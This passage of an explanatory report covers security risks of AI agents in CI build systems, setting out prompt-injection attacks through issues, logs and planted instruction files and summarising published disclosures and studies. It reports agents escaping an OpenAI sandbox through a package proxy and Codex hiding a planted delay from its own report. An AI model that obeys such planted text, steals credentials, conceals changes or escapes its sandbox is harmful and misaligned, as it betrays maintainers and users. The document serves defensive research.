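# AI agents with internet access in shared build systems: security risks and controls

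## What does an AI agent do in a build system, and what can it reach there?

Much modern software goes through an automated build system before it reaches users. Each time somebody changes the code, the system builds it, runs the tests and often publishes the result. Programmers call this continuous integration (CI), a term that here includes the automated publishing. For most of its history CI ran fixed scripts, but since about 2025 software teams have also been putting AI agents into it. An agent is a language model that pursues a stated goal by using tools, such as a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a browser or a code-hosting site's interface. In CI it might sort bug reports, review proposed changes or work out why a test failed. AI laboratories also run agents in systems made of much the same parts when they train and test new models.

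A build system is a risky place to run a program that acts on what it reads. The system holds the credentials for publishing software, and it takes in text and code from strangers. It usually has some route to the internet, and its jobs share storage. A fixed script mostly does the same thing whatever a stranger writes in a bug report, but an agent may change what it does in response to the text.

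Most of the public evidence comes from GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting platform, and its CI service, GitHub Actions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each supply a ready-made component for running their agents there. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on such agents, used GitHub's code search in September 2026 to count the CI configuration files that refer to each component. The search found about 30,300 files for Claude Code Action, 2,200 for Codex Action and 1,600 for Gemini CLI Action. These counts are a rough measure because they may include abandoned experiments and they miss any agent that a team starts another way.

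Agents that write code are far more common than those numbers suggest. They opened more than 40% of GitHub's pull requests (proposed code changes) in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*. CI has to test all of this code. Kumari reports in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* that GitHub Actions ran 3.26 billion times that month, more than four times as often as a year earlier.

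### From an event to a published package

The files and history of an open-source library on GitHub are stored in a repository, which a few maintainers typically control. A stranger who finds a bug can open an issue, which is a public post describing the problem. They can also copy the repository (the copy is called a fork), fix the bug there and open a pull request, which asks the maintainers to merge the fix.

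Either act is an event, and events start CI. The repository contains workflows, files that set which jobs run when a given event happens. A schedule, a manual command or the end of another workflow can also start one. GitHub assigns each job a runner, the usually temporary machine that executes it. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the job then works through a list of steps. Each step either runs shell commands or calls an action, a reusable component that somebody outside the project may have written. The workflow can also use a record of the event that started it, including the title and body of the issue or pull request, so text written by a stranger can enter the job as ordinary data.

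The job needs a token, a credential that carries a set of permissions, to do anything on GitHub. A job that only runs tests needs only permission to read the code, while one that answers issues needs permission to post comments. For services outside GitHub, the job needs a secret, which is a stored credential such as a publishing token or an API key.

The job then installs the packages the library depends on, most of them written by other people. Installing a package can run its author's code. The JavaScript package manager npm ran packages' installation scripts automatically until July 2026, when version 12 made them opt-in (The Hacker News, *npm 12 Disables Install Scripts by Default to Reduce Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Downloading every package again for each job is slow, so CI keeps copies in a cache for later jobs to restore. Larger organisations add an artifact store, a shared service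 that holds packages, container images (ready-made file systems for starting a program) and build outputs. An internal artifact store that fetches packages from the internet for machines that aren't allowed to connect directly is called a package proxy.

If the tests pass and a maintainer merges the fix, a release job uploads the new version to a public registry, and other people's build systems start to download it. The release job holds the most valuable credential in this sequence, because whoever has it can send code to every user of the library. The Hacker News reported that from January 2027 GitHub, which runs npm, will stop one risky form of this credential, npm tokens that bypass two-factor authentication, from publishing packages directly. These tokens will still be able to stage a package, which becomes public once a human approves it.

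Runners have generally had unrestricted internet access. In its March security roadmap, GitHub (2026) said that attackers could use this access to exfiltrate data from CI, and that it planned to add enforceable network boundaries for runners.

For security purposes, a build system is shared when jobs of different trust levels use the same cache, credentials, network or store, not merely when many teams use it. Suppose a job that handles strangers' issues can write to a cache from which the release job later restores its packages. Somebody who controls the issue job can then replace the stored packages with altered versions, which the release job will use as if they were the originals. This attack, called cache poisoning, works even if the issue job never had a publishing credential. Similarly, a shared credential is only as safe as the least trusted job that holds it.

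### Three deployments

Every agent has a harness, the software that assembles the model's prompt, runs its tool calls and enforces limits. The harness and the workflow together determine what the agent can do, so a model that is nearly harmless in one project can have dangerous powers in another.

The simplest deployment is an agent that triages issues or reviews pull requests. A maintainer writes the agent's goal into a prompt in the workflow, and the workflow adds the text of the issue or pull request, which a stranger may have written. Wang and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's repository for its coding agent Codex. In one job, the agent receives a new issue's title and body and suggests labels, and a second job applies them. Other agents of this type, studied by Isbarov and colleagues, can do more. They hold a token with write access to the repository, run shell commands on the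 runner and post comments that all contributors can see. They have the same internet access as the runner, except for anything the harness blocks.

Many products with "AI" in the name have none of these powers. Wang and colleagues classified 1,033 actions that appeared to be AI-assisted. They found that 160 were agentic, 572 used a language model without giving it such tools, and the rest contained no language model.

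GitHub has its own framework for this work, Agentic Workflows, which became generally available on 28 October 2026. Maintainers describe the task in plain English and the framework compiles the description into an ordinary workflow, according to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*. The agent has read-only access by default, and separate jobs with their own permissions handle write operations. This division is sensible, but a maintainer can undo it, because the protections do not cover direct write permissions or custom jobs, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026).

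A developer gives a coding agent an issue or a description of a feature, and the agent writes the code and opens a pull request. According to Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, the agent often needs read and write access to the repository, a shell, permission to install packages and a connection to CI, and in some deployments it can also reach cloud systems. It needs internet access to download packages.

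How much of an agent's work a person sees varies widely. Jha and colleagues rank coding systems from L0, plain autocompletion, to L5. At L3, the agent runs commands while a developer supervises the session and approves the risky ones. At L4, it plans, writes and tests unattended, and a human judges only the finished pull request. At L5, it starts maintenance work by itself, within a policy. The level depends on how a team uses the product, so the same agent can work at L2 in the morning and L4 overnight. The step to L4 matters most for a shared build system, because from L4 up, a mistake can reach shared systems before anyone has looked at it.

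GitHub has added some checks between the coding agent and the main code. Since October 2025, its Copilot coding agent has scanned the code it generates for vulnerabilities and exposed secrets and compared new dependencies with a database of known flaws, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026). Since June 2026, when a workflow uses its own token to open a pull request, the CI runs on that pull request wait until someone with write access approves them, according to documentation from RunsOn, a vendor of CI runners. Both checks apply to the code the agent submits and reveal little about what it did on the runner while writing that code.

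The remaining deployment is out of public view: AI laboratories train and evaluate agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, and a training exercise or test sets the agent's goal. OpenAI described its arrangement in a technical report on a security incident of July 2026. Each run got its own container with tools including a shell, Python, a browser and package installation. OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately from the container. Some workloads were supposed to have no internet access, while others could read web content through a service called WebCache, under central rules. The containers got packages from internal mirrors, including a copy of JFrog's artifact store, Artifactory, so that they would not contact public registries directly. Many of the workloads used the same Artifactory credential.

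The sandbox could not reach the internet, but the package proxy could. OpenAI says it gave Artifactory internet access only so that it could download and install packages. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) explains why this limit is weak. Administrators who draw up an egress allowlist, the list of outside destinations that a machine may contact, usually ask what data could leave through each entry. But a package proxy is also a running program with flaws and its own network connection, and an agent that takes over the proxy can use that connection.

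The useful measure is therefore an agent's transitive reach, meaning everything it can contact directly plus everything it could reach through systems it could take over. GitLab, a code-hosting company, points out that CI runners behind an allowlist have the same structure, so the measure also applies outside AI laboratories.

### The older rule for outside contributions

Open-source projects had to run strangers' code safely long before AI agents existed. GitHub handles this differently depending on which of two triggers starts the workflow, and its *Securely using pull_request_target* explains the reasoning behind each.

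With the `pull_request` trigger, GitHub takes the workflow file from the pull request itself. A stranger who opens a pull request from a fork therefore controls both the code and the instructions for running it, so GitHub gives that job a read-only token and withholds the other secrets.

With the `pull_request_target` trigger, GitHub takes the workflow from the repository's default branch, the maintainers' main line of code. The fork's code doesn't run unless the maintainers set the workflow to run it, so GitHub lets the job use the repository's secrets and a token with write access. Maintainers use this trigger, for example, to label pull requests from strangers.

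No job should both run untrusted code and have access to valuable credentials. Some projects need both, perhaps because their tests depend on a private registry. For these projects, GitHub Security Lab recommended two separate workflows. The first runs the untrusted code without privileges and saves the results as files. The second has access to the credentials and retrieves those files afterwards.

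Plenty of maintainers took a shortcut and had the privileged workflow fetch and run the stranger's code. The mistake caused several supply-chain compromises, and GitHub has spent a year closing it off:

- From December 2025, under GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), the privileged trigger always uses the workflow on the default branch, so an old and flawed copy on another branch no longer counts.
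- In June 2026 GitHub (2026) changed the standard checkout action, which copies code onto the runner, to refuse a fork's code in the commonest unsafe configurations.
- Workflows on the privileged trigger can now, by default, read the default branch's cache and not write to it.
- GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) set that date for blocking the trigger in public repositories unless a policy explicitly allows it. Private repositories are unaffected.

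All of this helps, but nearly all of it concerns the execution of code. GitHub tells maintainers who keep the privileged trigger to inspect a stranger's code only as data and never run it. That rule protects a script that labels pull requests, as long as the script handles the text correctly, but the text an agent inspects can change what the agent does next. According to Wang and colleagues, older injection attacks on workflows needed text that an interpreter would accept as code, while an attack on an agent needs only text that the agent will act on. A workflow can therefore follow GitHub's rule, run none of the stranger's code, and still let the stranger influence a job that holds secrets.

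An agent usually needs an API key for its language model, but `pull_request` withholds secrets such as API keys from forks. Isbarov and colleagues had to switch the workflow for Google's agent to `pull_request_target` to test it on pull requests from forks. A project that wants automatic review of strangers' contributions is under the same pressure to choose the trigger with more privileges.

The rule does not cover agents that triage issues, because no pull request is involved. GitHub says its June change excludes events such as comments on issues, and the December block applies to only one trigger. The old rule is still useful where it applies, because an attacker who steers an agent with a read-only token and no secrets worth stealing can do little with it.

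### Two sources of harm

An agent in a build system can do damage because an outsider steers it, or because it pursues its own task by means that nobody authorised. Both may look similar in the logs, for example as a stolen credential or a connection that should not exist, but some of the remedies differ.

The outsider uses prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term, attributes the weakness to the way language models process text. The operator's instructions and the outsider's text form one sequence of tokens, the units of text a model processes, and the model cannot reliably distinguish which parts have authority. In 2026, text in an issue started an attack on the coding assistant Cline that led to the unauthorised publication of a package.

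Under the quick test in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), prompt injection becomes dangerous when an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside. An attacker can then plant an instruction in that content telling the agent to fetch the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents that particular theft.

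An ordinary review agent can meet all three conditions even if nobody has been especially careless. Its job has secret credentials, even when the repository's code is public. The pull requests it reviews are untrusted content. It can also communicate with the outside by posting public comments, where anyone could read a leaked credential. Cutting off the runner's internet access would leave that channel open.

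However, the test is about data theft, and an agent in a build system can do other kinds of damage. An agent that approves a bad change or writes altered material to a cache harms the project's users even if no private data leaves the system.

It also assumes an attacker, and there was none in the OpenAI incident. In July 2026, agents trying to solve cybersecurity test problems broke out of their sandbox through the package proxy and then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Screening the text that agents read, or making strangers wait for a maintainer's approval, helps against prompt injection but would have done nothing here, because nobody had planted an instruction for the agents to find. Limits on credentials and network access apply in both cases, because they do not depend on why the agent made the attempt.

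## How can a stranger's text take control of an agent in the pipeline?

A stranger can attack an agent in CI just by opening an issue, if the workflow passes the issue's text to the agent and something with permissions then acts on the result. In May 2026 Wang and colleagues named this flaw agentic workflow injection. They define it as a flaw that lets text from a GitHub event (an issue, a pull request, a comment) enter an agent's prompt or other input and then influence the agent or a later part of the workflow, using the workflow's own authority. They assume an attacker who can post on the project's page like anyone else, but can't edit its workflows or settings and hasn't broken into GitHub or the runner.

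Researchers have divided the flaw into two patterns. In prompt-to-agent injection, the stranger's text changes what the agent does with its tools. In prompt-to-script injection, the text changes what the agent writes, and an ordinary script later in the workflow uses that output without checking that it is safe. The workflow that labels issues in OpenAI's Codex repository had both problems.

### From a bug report to a label

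The Codex workflow starts when anyone opens an issue. Its first job calls Codex Action with a prompt containing a maintainer's instructions to choose labels for the issue and return them as JSON, a structured text format. GitHub inserts the issue's title and body into the same prompt before the agent receives it. Codex Action can restrict who triggers it, but this workflow allows everyone. That is more or less necessary, because a triage agent that ran only on maintainers' issues would miss most bug reports.

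The stranger's words therefore reach the agent alongside the maintainer's instructions. Through this prompt-to-agent path, the agent may follow an instruction in the title or body and use whatever tools the job provides.

The issue's title and body also affect a later job. The agent's final message becomes the output of the first job, and a second job extracts the labels from it and attaches each one to the issue. The second job runs a plain script with no language model, so it can't be manipulated by instructions written in prose. But the script has no way to check whether the labels describe the bug or came from an instruction in the bug report. Through this prompt-to-script path, the stranger can influence the second job even though it doesn't take the issue's text as input.

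The damage in this case is probably small. In the simplified version that Wang and colleagues print, the issue number comes from GitHub's record of the event, not from the agent, so the script can only label the stranger's own issue. Google's example workflow for Gemini CLI Action instead triaged issues in batches and took both the issue numbers and the labels from the agent. The workflow validated the labels but didn't check that each number belonged to the batch, so an instruction in one issue could change the labels on an unrelated issue or pull request.

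Splitting the work between two jobs keeps write permission away from the agent but doesn't make the agent's output trustworthy. Wang and colleagues' analysis treats everything an agent writes as suspect once outside text has entered its prompt, even if the agent copied none of that text.

A model that has no tools and can only write text can also do harm in CI, depending on what the next step does with that text. GitHub published a template workflow in which such a model summarises each new issue and a script posts the summary as a comment. The template pasted the summary into a shell command before the shell parsed the command. A quotation mark in the summary could end the quoted text, and the shell would treat the rest of the summary as commands. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but Wang and colleagues found 93 workflows still using the old version.

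Outside text can also reach an agent through a build log. Isbarov and colleagues examined a workflow that gives Claude the logs of failed tests and asks it to repair the code. They added a test whose error message contained instructions disguised as deployment steps. In all five runs, the agent followed the instructions and moved a release tag, the marker that identifies a published version, to code nobody had reviewed.

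However, those runs came from the repository owner's account. When the researchers tried again from an outsider's fork, the agent never ran. The workflow looks for the pull request in a field of GitHub's event record, and GitHub leaves that field empty for forks. The researchers dropped the attack from their results because only someone with permission to push code to the repository could carry it out.

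### Instructions that arrive with the code

Many projects keep a file of instructions for coding agents: CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, AGENTS.md for Codex, and GEMINI.md for the Gemini CLI. It might explain how to run the tests or which conventions to follow. The harness loads the file when it starts and presents it to the model as guidance from the project's owners. According to Isbarov and colleagues, Claude Code Action tells the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md, and the Gemini CLI loads GEMINI.md as trusted project memory.

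Configuration-file injection works because the harness recognises the owner's guidance by the file's name and location, regardless of who wrote it. Suppose an agent reviews pull requests automatically. A stranger adds an instruction file to a fork and opens a pull request. The workflow's checkout step copies the code onto the runner as it would look after a merge, including the stranger's file, so that the agent can examine it. The harness loads that file before the review begins, so the stranger can instruct the agent on how to review the contribution before any maintainer has accepted it.

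An agent is less likely to follow a malicious instruction in a pull-request description than in an instruction file such as GEMINI.md. The workflow puts the description into the prompt as part of the task, at the level of a user's message, and recent models often refuse suspicious instructions they find there. Isbarov and colleagues tested the same request for a project's Gemini API key in both places. It failed on all three Gemini models they tried when it was in the pull-request description, but worked on all three when it was in GEMINI.md.

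Two other models in the study, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, resisted the instruction files as well, so the outcome depends on the model too. But even if a model gets better at refusing instructions in pull-request descriptions, the harness still loads the instruction file as the owner's guidance.

The safer `pull_request` trigger would have kept the Gemini key out of reach, but even with that trigger, the agent can still load the stranger's file and follow its instructions.

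Vendors also cannot simply stop trusting these files, because the agent needs to learn the project's real conventions, and a file it could ignore would be of little use. A workflow can delete the known instruction files from a stranger's branch before the agent starts, but the list of such files keeps growing. The Gemini CLI also loads custom commands from files in the repository, and Claude Code Action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues name both as possible attack channels but did not test them.

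The same risks exist outside GitHub. The same researchers made configuration-file injection work against Claude Code workflows they had built on GitLab and Hugging Face, because the attack only needs a checkout step that puts the stranger's file where the harness will load it.

### What an attacker can get out of it

The most obvious target is the job's credentials, which are often stored in several places on the runner. For example, the standard checkout action leaves the job's GitHub token in a file by default, where later steps can use it. An agent that can read files can find the token and include it in a review comment. The Gemini CLI removes its API key from the environment of the commands it starts, but in Isbarov and colleagues' attack the agent recovered the key from the parent process.

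An agent can also leak information that its token lets it access. In another of their tests, an issue framed as a routine diagnostic request led an agent built on Cline to list the owner's private repositories in its reply. The workflow let anyone start the agent by mentioning it in a comment.

Unauthorised changes range from a wrong label to a moved release tag or altered source code. The agent makes these changes with a credential it already holds, so the attacker doesn't need to steal one, and the changes appear in the logs as the work of the project's own automation.

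A subtler attack manipulates a code review. Isbarov and colleagues opened a pull request that added a security module to a web framework. The module checked a secret token with an ordinary comparison, which can stop at the first wrong character. An attacker who measures response times carefully may be able to work out the token piece by piece, so security code normally uses a comparison that always takes the same time. The pull request also contained a CLAUDE.md file with a claim that a separate security team reviewed such comparisons and an instruction to the reviewer not to flag them.

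Claude followed the restriction. It wrote in its review that the token comparison was handled appropriately, and it raised only issues unrelated to security. It had flagged the flaw when reviewing without the file.

Taking away the agent's shell and hiding credentials from it do not stop this attack, because the attacker has already written the bad code and only needs the agent to overlook it. The agent just reads code and posts a comment, as its owners intended. The planted instruction was also quite believable, since real companies do divide up reviews this way. If the project merges whatever the agent approves, the flaw goes in; otherwise, the person who decides starts from a review that reports no security problem.

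The remaining outcome is wasted money, which is more a nuisance than a disaster. A pull-request description can be 65,536 characters long, and a stranger can fill all of it for free and ask for a very long answer. Isbarov and colleagues found that one such pull request to a Claude Opus 4.7 reviewer cost $1.11, partly because the harness resends the whole conversation at every turn. A run in which the agent refused still cost $0.32. They project that a hundred pull requests would cost $32 to $111 and use 400 minutes of runner time.

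They also describe a more harmful version that they chose not to test, for legal and ethical reasons. A stranger could repeatedly submit material that the model provider forbids until the provider suspends the project's API key and the automatic reviews stop.

### How the disclosures built on each other

The published attacks start with *PromptPwnd*, Daelman's December 2025 report for the security company Aikido. Its main case was the workflow that triaged issues in Google's Gemini CLI repository. The agent in that workflow had a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud token, and a token that could write to issues and pull requests. It was permitted only a few tools, which let it print text and view, edit or comment on issues.

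Working on a private copy with test credentials, Aikido submitted an issue that looked like a complaint about a login button, followed by a block of text made to look like an extra section of GEMINI.md, the agent's instruction file. The agent followed the block and wrote the credentials into the body of the issue, even though no instruction file had changed.

Two precautions failed here. The workflow stored the title and body in environment variables, a standard defence that stops a shell from accidentally executing a stranger's text, but the model still read the text. The workflow also limited the agent to a short list of tools, but one of them could edit issues, which is harmless in a triage agent unless the agent also holds a secret.

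Daelman found the same pattern in workflows that use other agents, but the conditions varied. By default, Claude Code Action and Codex Action don't run for people without write access. A Claude workflow became dangerous once its maintainer turned that check off, while a Codex workflow became dangerous only if a second safety setting was also wrong.

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with researchers from Johns Hopkins University, published an attack called "Comment and Control". SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that it worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. The name plays on "command and control", the usual term for the channel through which attackers direct machines they have taken over. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API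 keys via prompt injection* describes GitHub itself as the channel in this attack. The attacker puts instructions in pull-request titles, issue bodies and comments, and needs no server elsewhere. In the Gemini case, the stolen API key appeared in a public comment.

Guan also targeted a better-protected agent, GitHub's Copilot, which had three runtime defences: environment variable filtering, secret scanning and a network firewall. In a text that ThreatCluster reposted, Guan reports bypassing all three. Isbarov and colleagues note that some of Guan's instructions were in HTML comments. GitHub doesn't display those on the page, so a maintainer could read the whole issue there and see nothing wrong.

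That spring, NVIDIA's security testers showed that an attacker can plant an instruction file without a hostile pull request. In *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, a developer asks Codex to change the greeting in a small program. The program depends on a library that the testers had made malicious. When the library runs during the build, it looks for signs of a Codex environment and writes its own AGENTS.md only if it finds them.

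Codex followed the instructions in the file. It added a five-minute delay to the program and left the change out of its pull request description. It also put a comment in the code asking any AI that summarised the change not to mention the delay. The attack worked even though the agent had no internet access during the test.

OpenAI answered that this adds little risk beyond that of a compromised dependency. That is partly right, because the attacker must already be running code in the build environment, and a malicious library would normally end up in the finished program anyway. But the agent adds the delay to the project's own source code, where it would remain after the library was removed. The change also arrives in a pull request that appears to do what the developer asked, which helps hide it.

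Most earlier attacks either left alone the check on who may start an agent or relied on maintainers to switch it off. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, June 2026), by a researcher at the Japanese company GMO Flatt Security, showed that the check itself could fail. Claude Code Action verified that the person behind an event had write access, but it exempted GitHub Apps, the automated accounts that owners install to do chores on a repository, on the assumption that an owner had approved them. But anyone can create an app, and an app can open issues in public repositories where nobody has installed it, so a stranger's app passed as a trusted caller. Only one of the action's two modes also checked that the caller was human.

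RyotaK's example was the workflow that triaged issues for Claude Code. Its prompt contained only the issue's number, and the agent fetched the text with a tool. Wang and colleagues recommend a similar design as safer because it keeps a stranger's words out of the maintainer's instructions. But the issue text imitated an error message from the fetching tool, and the agent ran the commands in it as if to recover from a failed read. Daelman had also found that credentials could leak when Claude gathered the text itself. Passing only the number may well reduce the risk, but the agent still reads what the stranger wrote.

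The attacker could then steal the credentials a job uses to prove its identity to outside services. With these, the attacker could pose as the job to Anthropic's server and get a token that can change the repository's code and workflows. Anthropic ran a similar workflow in Claude Code Action's repository, so a malicious change there could have spread to the projects that use the action.

RyotaK found another route that didn't depend on the exception for apps. Anthropic's published example of a triage workflow let anyone start the agent, and many projects had copied it. The job's token could edit issues, and an attacker could make the token appear in the summary that the action posted publicly. The attacker could then wait for a maintainer to write an issue that called on Claude, and use the token to change the text before the agent fetched it. The action checked who opened the issue but not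 whether someone else had edited it, so a second, more powerful workflow would treat the attacker's text as the maintainer's. Anthropic now makes the action ignore text that somebody edits after the workflow starts. Attackers were using variants of these misconfigurations before RyotaK published.

In August 2026, Novee Security presented attacks on Claude Code, the Gemini CLI and Codex at the Black Hat conference. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that a single untrusted issue could trigger them, and that Novee found the flaws in the vendors' own repositories, running the default configurations. The defaults matter because a vendor could blame many of the earlier cases on a maintainer who had loosened a setting. With Claude Code, hidden instructions in an issue could lead to code execution on the runner, which might expose API tokens and let the attacker modify the repository,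 according to SC Media. A later flaw let an attacker steal data from the runner by encoding it in requests to a Hugging Face repository that the attacker controlled. Many AI projects have good reason to contact that site.

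## How common is this weakness, and do newer models resist it?

Researchers mostly chose the workflows described so far because they looked weak. To measure how common the flaw is more broadly, Wang and colleagues built an analyser called TaintAWI and ran it on 13,392 public workflows from 10,792 repositories. Each workflow calls at least one action that the researchers had catalogued as AI-assisted. TaintAWI flagged 519 cases, and the researchers reviewed each one by hand and confirmed 496 as exploitable. Of these, 343 were new. Other people had already reported the remaining 153, but the projects had not fixed them.

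The confirmed cases make up about 3.7% of the workflows, so most projects that use AI in CI do not have this flaw. But the rate varies greatly with the action a project uses.

### Following a stranger's text through a workflow

TaintAWI analyzes workflow files without running them. It uses taint analysis, an established technique that marks data from untrusted sources and tracks where it goes. The analysis requires information about which of an action's inputs end up in the model's prompt, which outputs the model writes, and whether the action can restrict who starts it. Wang and colleagues used a language model to extract these facts from each action's documentation and code. Its answers matched those of human reviewers on 95.9% of the fields in a sample of 100 records.

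TaintAWI then graphs how data moves between the steps and jobs of a workflow. It marks any text a stranger can write, such as an issue's title and body, a comment or a branch name. If marked text reaches an agent's prompt, it records a prompt-to-agent path. It also marks everything the model writes in response, and records a prompt-to-script path if that output reaches a command that changes something.

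Finally, TaintAWI discards any path that a stranger can't trigger, for example because only maintainers can start the workflow. Of the 881 workflows with a path, 362 had an effective guard. Telling the model in the prompt to ignore injection attempts doesn't count as a guard.

Most of the confirmed cases, 393 of 496, used GitHub's ai-inference action, which sends a prompt to a model and returns text, and is not an agent. About half of the 795 workflows in the sample that use it were exploitable. Many of the exploitable ones had copied the faulty issue-summary template that GitHub corrected in February. By comparison, 31 of 244 workflows using Google's Gemini CLI Action were exploitable, as were 14 of 492 using Codex Action and 13 of 5,212 using Claude Code Action.

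Access control probably explains much of this difference. Of the ten most used actions, only Claude Code Action and Codex Action have a setting for who may start them, and both normally run only for people with write access. Wang and colleagues found such a setting in only 21 of the 1,033 actions they examined, although the comparison is slightly unfair because some of those actions contain no language model. Project owners rarely add the missing control themselves. Only 56 of the 881 workflows with a path had an effective check of their own.

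"Confirmed" means that a person reviewed the case and agreed that a stranger's text could reach a prompt or a command without an effective guard. Because nobody attacked these projects, the review doesn't establish that the model would follow a planted instruction, that the job holds anything worth stealing, or even that the workflow still runs. Wang and colleagues prioritized 187 of the 343 new cases because their repositories had at least one star (a user's bookmark) or one successful workflow run. The other 156 apparently had neither, and some are probably abandoned experiments.

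The study also misses some real cases. The researchers sampled 400 alerts that other scanners had raised and TaintAWI had not, and 13 were genuine. TaintAWI follows text from GitHub's record of an event, so it doesn't cover a planted CLAUDE.md file or an issue that the agent fetches for itself. It also treats each action's access check as working, so the very low figure for Claude Code Action doesn't reflect the flaw in that check that RyotaK published in June.

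### Nine models against the same attacks

Isbarov and colleagues tested whether models obey planted instructions in live workflows. Their framework, GitInject, creates a temporary public repository, installs a workflow, submits the attack, examines the result and deletes the repository. The researchers ran eleven attacks, five times each, against agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. A program checked whether a stolen credential had appeared on GitHub. A language model judged whether a code review had missed the planted flaw, and the researchers checked each of those verdicts.

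Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack, but the results depended heavily on the model and on where the instruction was placed. The table counts attacks, not runs, and excludes the attack that only wastes money, which worked on all four agents.

| Model | Successful attacks through pull-request or issue text | Successful attacks through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
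| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every attack in ordinary text, but all except Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 followed both instruction files. One file contained a request for a credential, and the other contained an instruction for the reviewer to overlook a security flaw.

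The newest Claude and GPT models in the test did better than the older ones, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model tested, followed both files. Two attacks per model are too few to show a trend, and the experiment can't separate the effect of a model's training from that of its general ability or its system prompt.

The difference between the two columns doesn't seem to depend on the attacks' exact wording. The researchers had a model write ten new versions of each of two attacks and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 worked when placed in CLAUDE.md and failed when placed in the pull-request description.

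The file attacks also worked in every run on GitLab and Hugging Face. The same instructions in a pull-request description failed on GitLab, as they had on GitHub, but on Hugging Face they led to a stolen token in all five runs and a corrupted review in one. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent gives pull-request text the same authority as the owner's instructions, but they didn't examine the agent to confirm this. A model that seems safe on one platform may not be safe on another.

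The Gemini results in the table apply only to projects that have switched Google's workflow to the privileged trigger, as the researchers did. Google's documentation includes a security warning about this option. The researchers told the vendors about the flaws before releasing the attacks, so some of the table's results may no longer hold.

The zeros are weak evidence that a model resists an attack. If an attack fails five times out of five, its true success rate could still be as high as 43.4%, using a standard 95% confidence interval. Opening a pull request is free, so an attacker can try many times. If an attack works one time in ten, all five test runs would fail 59% of the time, but an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 88% chance of at least one success.

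Tests with more attempts do find weaknesses in models that showed none here. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, engineers at the monitoring company Datadog, cites an estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 40.7% chance of a successful injection against Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the attempts are independent, that is roughly one success in 200, which five runs would almost never reveal. The estimate is 21.7% for the newer Claude Opus 4.6, and 58.4% in only ten attempts for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. These estimates are not specific to CI, but they suggest that newer and larger models are more resistant to injection and that a persistent attacker can still succeed.

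*AutoRedClaw* (October 2026), a later test of coding agents, supports the same conclusion. It includes 30 cases in which someone has planted instructions in emails, files or web pages. The instructions worked in 23.3% of cases against Codex and 16.7% against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5, a model that had resisted all of GitInject's attacks in ordinary text. Claude Code was safer than Codex but got less done, with a utility score of 36.7%. Neither study tested a successor to Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4, so how well the newest models resist instruction files in CI is still unknown.

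### Why simulated attacks give the wrong answer

A live GitInject run takes one or two minutes and uses up a repository, so simulating the attacks would be more convenient. To check whether simulation works, Isbarov and colleagues rebuilt a set of CI attacks in AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, three existing benchmarks that test agents with imitation tools. They compared the benchmarks' verdicts with live results for 69 combinations of attack, model and task.

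AgentDojo classed ten (71.4%) of the 14 combinations that had worked live as safe, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14. AgentDojo also predicted success for eight of the 55 combinations that had failed.

The misses happen because a simulator has to make up the reply to each of the agent's tool calls. On a real runner, an agent that obeys an instruction to look for the token left by the checkout step will find it. In the simulation no checkout step has run, so the same agent finds nothing, and the benchmark records a failed attack even though the model did what the attacker wanted. The false alarms happen when the simulation lets the agent do something the live runner would prevent, such as send data to an outside server that the runner's sandbox would block.

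Overall accuracy hides this problem. InjecAgent and ToolEmu agreed with the live results 79.7% of the time, compared with 73.9% for AgentDojo, but a program that called every attack harmless would also have scored 79.7%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the benchmarks, which were not designed for CI. Six of the ten attack tasks the researchers chose for it relied on something that exists only on a live runner. The 71.4% is therefore not AgentDojo's general error rate, and a simulator that imitated the runner's files and credentials would presumably do better. Still, a good score on a general benchmark is poor evidence that an agent is safe in a build system.

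### The hackerbot-claw campaign

Hidden text addressed to AI appears on GitHub, but *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) found that its main use was by projects directing their own agents. In late February 2026, however, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked a series of well-known repositories.

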